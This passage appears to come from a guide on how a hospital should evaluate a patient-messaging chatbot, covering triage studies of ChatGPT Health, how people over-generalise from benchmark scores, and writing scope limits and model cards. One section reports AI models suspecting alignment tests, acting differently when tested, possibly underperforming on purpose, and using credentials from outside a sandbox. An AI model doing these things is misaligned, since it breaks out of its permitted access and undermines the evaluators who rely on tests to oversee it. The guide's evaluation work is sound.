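Volunteers acting out a scenario are also not ill or frightened, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. If the trial goes well, the hospital could move on to a few real patients, with staff watching each conversation, as the Boston doctors did.

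### The ChatGPT Health study

People can also read too much into a bad result. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. They then varied each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, by changing the patient's race or sex, adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters:

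- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The instructions required it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

For only four of the 60 vignettes was D the single correct answer. They covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 52% is the share of under-rated answers on these four vignettes, as Ramaswamy and colleagues set out in their supplement:

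| Emergency | Information in the message | Under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| All four vignettes | | 33 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The 16 answers to each vignette are also nearly repeats of one another, so the 64 answers are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than answers to 64 different emergencies would be.

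Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health did not underrate the urgency in any of its 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 answers would lower the share of underrated emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers included.

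Stated carefully, the study found that in January 2026, when it had to pick a letter, ChatGPT Health usually under-rated one kind of asthma attack and sometimes under-rated diabetic ketoacidosis. Public accounts made broader claims. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, reported that the tool under-rated more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, though it also mentioned the good results on textbook emergencies. In the subtitle of *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, youcanknowthings wrote that over half were "told to stay home", but every under-rated emergency got the advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Sumant Ranji, who directs a US centre for better diagnosis, drew on this study and the Bean trial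 to advise patients against using any public chatbot for diagnosis or triage, although the two studies had tested four systems between them.

The study's other main finding has had less attention and does not depend on the four emergency vignettes. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal blood results. The banner never appeared in ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Checking whether the banner appeared requires no judgement about how urgent a case is.

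### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 52% came from the test's setup. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, in four formats. For two of the formats, they rewrote the vignettes in the words a patient might use, keeping every fact, and a doctor checked the rewrites. When a model answered in free text, two automated judges converted the answer into a letter.

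| Message | Answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-rated on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without the instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The last two rows use the same messages, yet the rate of under-rated emergencies more than doubles when the model answers in free text. The answers help explain why. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. The scale has no letter for "today", so they often chose C, which counts as a miss. All the free-text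 misses on the four emergencies were Cs.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers, including two of these, judged that both were safe and that C was the appropriate level. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department immediately. The three physicians in the original study had based the emergency label on clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely with one another across the vignettes. Part of the measured error therefore comes from doctors disagreeing about the right answer, which a better chatbot could not fix.

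Still, advice such as "go if your ketones are high" is safe only if the patient follows it. Many participants in the Bean trial did not pick up even a diagnosis that the chatbot had mentioned. Scoring conditional advice as a miss is too harsh, but scoring it as a success would assume that the patient checks the ketones and acts on the result. Only a test with users could show which score is more accurate.

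#### Two studies with opposite results

An earlier study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggested the opposite. Five models did better with patient-style messages and free-text answers (70.1% correct) than with exam-style instructions (63.6%). In a separate test on one asthma case, three of the models chose the right multiple-choice letter in 0% to 24% of attempts, but recommended emergency care every time they answered in free text.

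The earlier study used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a doctor's direction, and some of its patient-style messages left out measurements. The later study used the original vignettes and kept every fact. The earlier study also changed several things at once, including the general instructions to the model, while the later one varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately.

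The researchers put most weight on a third explanation, that judges had to convert free-text answers into letters. This helps explain why free text did worse than a letter in the later study. But judges also converted the free-text answers in the earlier study, where free text did better, so the conversion alone can't explain why the two studies got opposite results. The differences between the cases seem at least as important.

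An early version of the paper concluded that format, "not model capability", caused the failures. The current version withdraws this conclusion. The model gave a new answer in each format, so a change in score may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. The evidence shows that format matters a great deal, but it does not show that the models' judgement was sound.

#### What the reanalysis leaves open

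Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six general models through a programming interface, without whatever OpenAI adds to ChatGPT Health. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-rated one of the four emergencies when given the basic versions. That is the closest comparison for the 17%, but one miss in four answers is too little to show whether the product was better or worse than the six models. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT Health rates emergencies reliably, and the original study doesn't show that chatbots in general fail to.

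OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the original study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The journal's referees had already raised similar objections, and one suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. In their published replies, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that restricting answers to letters made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They also added the restriction to the paper's limitations. They conceded that four emergency vignettes were few, but argued that the failures were clear and could harm patients. They also argued that real users would write less complete messages, so real performance was unlikely to be better.

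The Bean trial supports their point about incomplete messages, but real users can also answer questions, which the test did not allow. About 37% of the free-text answers in the reanalysis included at least one question for the patient, and none received a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which the model can ask questions and get scripted patient answers before it decides.

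The hospital could run that experiment with the asthma case. A nurse would write in advance the patient's answers to likely questions, such as whether the inhaler is still helping. The hospital would then score the advice in terms of its own services, with separate categories for "ambulance now", "emergency department now" and "seen today".

### When a model suspects a test

Exam-style instructions can also reveal that a message is part of a test, and a model that detects this may behave differently. This matters most for tests of a model's character and alignment, such as whether it is honest or stays within its permissions, because people rely on these tests to learn how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

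The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases in one such test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

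Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. One test placed the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model may be better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, and Anthropic's comparison suggests it voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Mythos 5.2. If so, voiced suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the low rate.

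A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting differently because of it. Evaluators can look for a difference by comparing the cases where the model raised the possibility with those where it didn't. But if it raised the possibility in 96% of cases, a test with 500 cases would leave only 20 where it didn't. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 16%. It may also have suspected a test in those cases without saying so.

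Failures in these tests are still useful. If a model takes credentials from outside its sandbox, the developer learns that the model is able and sometimes inclined to do this, and can fix the cause or restrict its access. The failure rate in real use may be higher or lower than in the test. It might be lower, for example, if the model broke a rule in the test because it had concluded that nothing real was at stake.

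Tests of ability are less affected by whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that writes a correct proof has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can't do, because it could have done worse on purpose. A good result on a behaviour test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in real use, because the model may follow the rules only when it suspects a test.

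Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The hospital could do this by taking real messages it has already received, removing the patients' identities, and sending the messages through the same system in the same form as new ones. Nurses could then review a mixture of test and live drafts without knowing which is which. If they accept 80% of the test drafts and 65% of the live ones for the same types of message, the hospital should rely on the lower figure until it finds out why the rates differ.

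## How people extend a score to cases it does not cover

However carefully the hospital tests the chatbot, patients will write about things the tests didn't cover. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to fly two weeks after an operation. The nurse who reads the chatbot's draft reply has no pass rate for such messages, so she guesses how far to trust it from its good result on a medical exam and the good replies she has seen it write about other matters. Researchers have studied how people make such guesses and where they go wrong.

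### The human generalisation function

Inferring one ability from another usually works with people. A doctor who can diagnose a rare tropical disease can almost certainly advise on a sprained ankle, because medical students learn the simple things first. A language model doesn't learn in that order, and it may fail at a task that looks easier than one it has just completed.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalisation function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), which is how likely a person thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′. The nurse applies this function when a good reply about antibiotics changes what she expects of a reply about flying.

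To measure the function, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. For most random pairs of questions, the two estimates were the same. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 examples.

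People changed their beliefs in partly predictable ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether seeing one answered would change people's beliefs about the other. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model being judged had answered the first question correctly.

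#### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which one model can do everything another can and still serve its user worse. In a version with numbers added, a user has 100 questions on arithmetic, 50 on single-variable calculus, and 50 on multivariable calculus, which students learn later. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus.

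A user tries two models, A and B, on a few questions. A fails at calculus, so the user gives it only arithmetic. B succeeds at calculus, so the user assumes it can also do arithmetic, which is easier, and gives it everything.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 100 right | 100 of 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not asked | 0 of 50 right |
| Multivariable calculus | Not asked | 50 of 50 right |
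| Score on a benchmark of all 200 questions | 50% | 75% |
| Share right of the questions the user gives it | 100% | 75% |

B scores higher on the benchmark because the mix of questions is fixed in advance, but in use the mix depends on what the user believes about each model. B gives this user 50 more right answers than A and 50 more wrong ones, so whether it is worse for them depends on how much the errors matter. B may be the better choice for homework, but A is better for questions such as drug doses, where a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good.

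#### How much the data support the example

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They used BERT's predictions in place of new survey answers, and varied how sure a user would have to be before relying on a model. When the user had to be 50% sure, the predicted beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569. GPT-4 was still first at 90%. At 99%, which suits a user for whom errors have serious consequences, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392.

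That reversal is small, and it rests on predicted beliefs. At the 99% threshold, the score is also close to users' average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so getting fewer wrong barely improves GPT-4's score. The scores do suggest that users would be too hopeful about all eight models. On average, they would give each model a chance of just over 60% of being right on questions that it went on to get wrong.

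The eight models are now old, and today's models fail on different questions. Measuring how well people can predict those failures would require a new survey.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People may make these guesses because they judge an AI by how hard a task would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". A teacher can reasonably infer high ability when a pupil solves a hard problem, and low ability when the pupil gets an easy one wrong. People who project apply the same reasoning to an AI, even though different tasks are hard for an AI than for a person.

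The researchers measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67% on average, but ChatGPT's successes had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Other participants then predicted how either a random person or ChatGPT would do. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, they lowered their estimates by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was zero, so participants made only about half the distinction between ChatGPT and a person that they should have.

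Projection also affected which problems people gave the AI. In another experiment, 117 participants could assign each problem to a person or an AI. They made 60 choices, seeing the result of each, before settling on a policy for ten easy and ten hard problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems.

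When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both types of question. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. In this set-up, trusting the AI with everything gave about 13.2 right answers out of 20, not far below the 14.4 from the best policy, while never using the AI would have given 10.1. In a hospital, trusting the AI with everything may be the worse mistake, because one bad reply about chest pain can outweigh many good ones about parking.

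The same reasoning can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some failures of Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. The failed answers were equally useless, but some were much odder than others. When asked which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or, more oddly, compare baby foods. Of the parents who saw the odder failures, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Yet parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful.

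#### A result that doesn't fit

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same result but did not find it. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

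More failures led to lower bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect differences of about five cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones.

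Anthis and colleagues suggest that an unusual pattern of errors may not put people off if they can see the pattern. Participants could see at a glance how complex a diagram was, so they could learn when the tool would fail. Parents had no such clue to when Dewey would misread a question, and a nurse cannot tell from a patient's message which drafts to suspect. The hospital's case therefore seems closer to Dewey's, though no one has tested this explanation.

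#### Experts make the same inference

Technical or professional training doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses researchers who use language models to simulate the people they study. When a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers may expect the resemblance to hold on related tasks. The paper cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably say which sentences contain one. A person who could define metaphor would find it easy to identify those sentences.

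Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a 2023 experiment in which highly trained consultants got access to GPT-4. Their productivity fell when they misjudged whether GPT-4 could do a task.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. A nurse who knows a lot about wounds may therefore see ten good drafts about wounds and start to trust the chatbot on drug interactions, where she is least able to catch its errors.

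### Averages that hide a weak score

An average can mislead even a reader who never looks beyond the cases tested. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, a paper published in July, imagine a model with these scores:

| Quality | Score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.92 |
| Factuality | 0.41 |
| Fluency | 0.95 |
| Coherence | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.79 |

The hospital needs true replies. An average of 0.79 makes the system seem competent but doesn't show that its replies are true. A fluent false reply is no safer than a clumsy one, and may be more dangerous because a patient is more likely to believe it.

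Gilda and Gilda call the resulting overconfidence "trust inflation". For uses where safety matters, they recommend judging a system by its lowest score, here 0.41, rather than its average. They compared the two methods on HELM, a public set of leaderboards from Stanford University. Among 54 models tested on ten tasks, none of the five with the highest averages was among the five with the highest minimum scores. On a smaller leaderboard of 22 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth by average but twelfth by lowest score, because it had scored 0.28 on a mathematics test.

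Ranking models by their weakest score can also mislead. On the larger leaderboard, one of the lowest results came from a translation test that scores overlap with a reference translation. Even good translations score far below 1 on it, so the ranking partly reflects translation ability, which may not matter to a hospital that writes only in English. The two researchers accept that the minimum is the cautious end of a range. Giving the weakest of the four scores half the total weight, for example, yields 0.66. They mainly want evaluators to state which method they used, and to use the minimum when failure on one quality ruins the others, such as when a coherent reply is false.

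The paper shows that an average can hide a low score, but it doesn't test how readers respond to averages. A manager who sees only 0.79 can't see the 0.41, and there is some evidence that she might assume all four scores are near 0.79. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. The hospital can avoid the problem by asking the vendor for the separate scores and setting a minimum for each one that matters.

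### When the cases change

A nurse can also extend a score to cases it does not cover without consciously guessing, if the cases change and she keeps relying on the score as before. The change may come from equipment or staff rather than the patients. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which X-ray scanner and technician had produced the image. If a hospital bought a new scanner, such a model could become less accurate without any doctor seeing a reason to trust it less.

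Researchers call cases that resemble a model's training data "in-distribution" and others "out-of-distribution". Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared how often people agreed with an AI on each kind. They used two sets of records for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and one set of short biographies for guessing a person's profession. Researchers can create out-of-distribution cases by, for example, training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

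For the defendants, people agreed with the AI less often on out-of-distribution cases and accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. Teams of a person and an AI occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone. For the biographies, however, people agreed with the AI more often on out-of-distribution cases.

In *You'd Better Stop!*, another experiment from 2021, Chiang and Yin reported that people relied on a model more when cases fell outside its training distribution. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the task, so we can't assume that people will become more careful when cases change. Agreement rates also don't show whether people noticed the change, since a participant may reject a prediction about a young defendant only because it looks wrong.

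People can adjust their trust when they are warned that a case is unusual. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gave users a confidence score based on how far a case differed from the model's usual data, and users trusted predictions with low scores less. A chatbot's draft normally comes with no such warning. Even if a hospital tested the chatbot only on messages about adults, its reply to a message about a four-year-old sounds just as confident.

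### How a stated accuracy affects trust

The vendor's 85% may influence nurses before they read any drafts. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how such figures affected 1,994 people. Participants read about a speed date and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

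In one experiment, researchers told different groups that a model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave another group no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in how often people followed them came from the stated accuracy. People who saw 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who saw a lower figure or none. Paying participants for correct predictions made no detectable difference, though the bonuses were small.

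After 20 dates, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. The stated figure still affected how often people switched to the model's answer when they had disagreed with it, but less. It accounted for about 6% of the variation before this feedback and about 1.4% afterwards.

Two follow-up experiments varied how well people saw the model perform. A stated accuracy of 90% still produced significantly more trust than one of 60% when the model got everything right, but not when it got only 55% right. When the researchers compared 90% with 50% instead, the stated figure affected trust even after people saw the model perform poorly. Seeing a model perform poorly therefore weakens the effect of its advertised score but doesn't always remove it.

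Nurses rarely get a clear summary of a model's accuracy, and without one, people may not notice that a system's stated confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each suggestion came with a confidence figure, and these figures averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the 80% group, only 26% of people realised that the AI was overconfident, even after a practice phase. That group accepted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the group with accurate figures, and the AI's help improved its accuracy by 7 points instead of 12.

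The understated figures did about as much damage. People in the 60% group rejected more good advice and gained only 6.5 points.

### Trust and distrust that spread between tasks

A single hospital chatbot may explain scans, answer questions about drugs and book appointments. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people judge each function separately. They had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

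People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. So if one nurse finishes a month of scan questions believing the chatbot is right 90% of the time and another believes 50%, the first might start on drug questions with an estimate about 12 points higher than the second's, despite having no evidence about drugs.

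Experience on one task probably changed people's expectations of another, although part of this link could come from people who are optimistic about AI in every task. The order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted people's starting estimates on the next one when the analysis left out their reported beliefs.

The researchers treat judging the AI afresh on each task as the rational response. That standard may be too strict, since a person who doesn't know how an AI's abilities are related could sensibly take good work on one task as weak evidence about another. The danger is greater if people are slow to correct a bad first guess, as the participants were. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had watched it ten times. After one wrong answer, they should lower their estimate to about 64% under the laws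 of probability. Participants adjusted only about half as much as they should have, which in this example would leave the estimate at about 67%.

These estimates affected behaviour. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they felt confident in their own ability.

Distrust spreads in the same way. A nurse who sees the chatbot get appointment times wrong may start to doubt its advice on preparing for a scan, even if that advice is excellent. Biswas and colleagues cite two studies in which distrust spread from one system to others. In one, by Richardson and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In the other, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became warier of AI systems in general. People who saw a human do the same became warier of humans, but to a lesser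 degree.

#### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than they do. Yin and colleagues cite two studies that found this pattern, known as algorithm aversion. They also cite a study by Logg and colleagues in which people instead trusted a prediction more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

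These results are easier to reconcile if people's trust depends on what they have seen of a system. In the data from Vafa and colleagues, a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change people's minds (a predicted 46% of the time, against 32%). A manager who has read the vendor's brochure has seen a high score and no mistakes, while a nurse who has used the chatbot for a week has probably seen a few mistakes, perhaps including a ridiculous one. It is reasonable to expect the manager to trust the chatbot too much and the nurse to trust it either too much or too little. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared buyers with users, but the hospital can easily check it by asking both groups to estimate the pass rate for each type of message before they see the audit.

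### From a benchmark score to a different task

None of these experiments gave people a benchmark score for one kind of task and then measured how far they relied on the system for another. Yin and colleagues showed people a score, but the task was always speed dating. Biswas and colleagues changed the task, but participants learned about the AI from its answers and never saw a score. Vafa and colleagues covered many subjects, but they showed people a single answer and recorded their beliefs rather than how far they relied on the system.

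A high exam score plausibly makes nurses accept bad drafts on matters the exam didn't cover, since people rely more on an AI when they are told its score, and their opinion of it on one task carries over to others. But nurses' own knowledge might protect them, which a study of speed-dating predictions couldn't show, and a score might affect trust on other tasks less than experience with the AI does.

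The hospital could test this by giving all its nurses the same 40 drafts, 20 on textbook facts about drugs and 20 replying to vague messages about new symptoms, with five serious errors planted in each set. A random half of the nurses would first read that the chatbot scored 85% on a medical exam. If those nurses approved more of the faulty replies about symptoms than the other nurses did, the score would have led them to trust the chatbot too much in cases the score does not cover. If they approved more of the sound replies but no more of the faulty ones, the score would have helped them.

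## Writing limits on use

Suppose the hospital's tests show that the chatbot drafts good replies about preparing for scans and poor ones about new symptoms. The hospital needs a scope restriction, a limit on the cases for which staff may use the chatbot. The restriction has to be specific enough that someone can tell from a message, or from last month's records, whether staff followed it.

### A weak restriction and a strong one

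The hospital's first attempt might read:

> The chatbot helps staff with routine patient enquiries. It is not a substitute for professional medical advice. Staff should use their clinical judgement, especially in complex or urgent cases.

Two nurses could both follow this and treat the same message differently. "Chest feels a bit odd since the new tablets, can it wait till Monday?" may look routine to one nurse, because the patient sounds unworried, and urgent to another. A stronger version would settle seven points:

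| Part | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Permitted task | Drafting replies to questions about preparing for a CT, MRI or ultrasound scan |
| Users | Registered nurses on the messaging team |
| Inputs | Typed messages in English about patients aged 18 or over, without photographs |
| Conditions | Version 4.1 of the chatbot, with the hospital's current scan leaflets. A nurse opens the patient's record and approves each draft before sending it. |
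| Handover to an expert | The chatbot writes no draft if the message mentions a symptom, a medicine, pregnancy or kidney disease, or asks about anything else. The duty nurse reads these messages within 15 minutes. |
| Who decides | The duty nurse rules on doubtful messages. Only the head of nursing may add a task, after an audit of 200 drafts of that kind. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, the hospital changes the leaflets, or nurses reject more than 10 of 50 drafts in a monthly check |

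Whether a message is "routine" depends on the reader, but "preparing for a scan" names the message's subject and matches what the hospital tested. "Staff" would include a receptionist, who might not notice a wrong instruction about fasting. The limits on inputs exclude photographs of rashes and messages about children, which the tests didn't cover.

Telling nurses to "use clinical judgement" amounts to telling them to be careful, and nobody can check afterwards whether they were. If they are told to open the record before sending a draft, a manager can count how many drafts went out without that step, because the computer system logs when a record is opened.

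The handover rule applies to some messages that the permitted task would otherwise let the chatbot handle. "Do I take my metformin before the scan?" is a question about preparing for a scan, but the answer can depend on the patient's kidneys. The message names a medicine, so it goes to a nurse. The rule also sets a time limit, because a message that the chatbot declines and nobody reads may be more dangerous than a poor draft.

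Naming who decides stops a busy team from widening the limit one exception at a time. The expiry rule exists because the test results describe one version of the chatbot. If nurses normally reject one draft in ten, a monthly sample would exceed 10 rejections by chance only about 1% of the time. If the rate rose to three in ten, the check would catch it about 92% of the time.

To test the wording, the hospital could give two nurses the same 50 old messages and ask each which ones the restriction permits. If they often disagree, the restriction needs rewriting.

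A strict limit can also exclude cases the AI would handle well. If a hospital's chatbot must pass every message that mentions a medicine to a nurse, the nurse has to answer "I finished my antibiotics last week, is the scan still on?" even though the chatbot would probably have done well. The hospital can use such messages in the audit it relies on to decide whether to widen the limit. A limit can also be easy to check but still leave gaps. Software that looks for named symptoms may miss a message from a patient who writes "been feeling funny".

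The audit result needs a written limit too, such as "These figures cover version 4.1's drafts on scan preparation for adults and are not evidence about any other use." Otherwise a manager may quote the figures when the maternity ward asks for a chatbot.

### Model cards and their out-of-scope field

The hospital could start from whatever limits the model's developer has published. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- or two-page document stating its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. They took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", is a limit that a program can enforce by counting the tokens, which are words or parts of words.

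Developers have often written vaguer limits. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes the model card for the language model Falcon-180B, which lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. A company could do almost any assessment and call it adequate. *Building Trust* (2024) finds that statements of "intended use" usually cover who will use a model and for what, but not how. The hospital's restriction covers how by specifying that a nurse opens the record before sending a draft.

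Many model cards state no limits on use. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Of the sections on uses that developers had filled in, 8.1% described uses to avoid.

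Newer studies have examined different sets of models. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face model cards, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 cards for popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covered the 500 most-downloaded models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to extract documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

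| Study | Models | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards | Section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 most downloaded | Section on limitations | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 with cards | Any mention of out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular | Section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
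| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* | 500 most downloaded | Safety-related fields | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | Technical limitations | 16.7% |

The high figures come from small or popular samples and from looser definitions. In both large samples, about one model in six had documented limitations. The two studies chose models and searched for text in different ways, so the similar figures don't show that nothing changed between 2022 and 2026. Erfan and colleagues also found no intended use recorded for any model, probably because of a fault in the extraction program. Some cards do have a section on intended use, including the one for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4.

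A limit can also be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 97 section names for usage information, so someone who searches a card for "out-of-scope" may miss the limit. These figures describe models that anyone can download. A hospital buying a commercial chatbot would have to ask the vendor for its documents.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared the models' downloads with those of similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch, but there was no clear effect in the other. The experiment couldn't show whether the new users kept to the limits in the cards, and a card that attracts more users without changing how they use the model could increase misuse.

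### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

A model card sets limits on how a model should be used. Evaluation results also need limits on their use, and two newer kinds of document provide for them.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The description of what they evaluated includes a statement of when the findings go out of date, for example after the model is trained further or where people use it changes. The hospital could copy that statement into the expiry line of its restriction.

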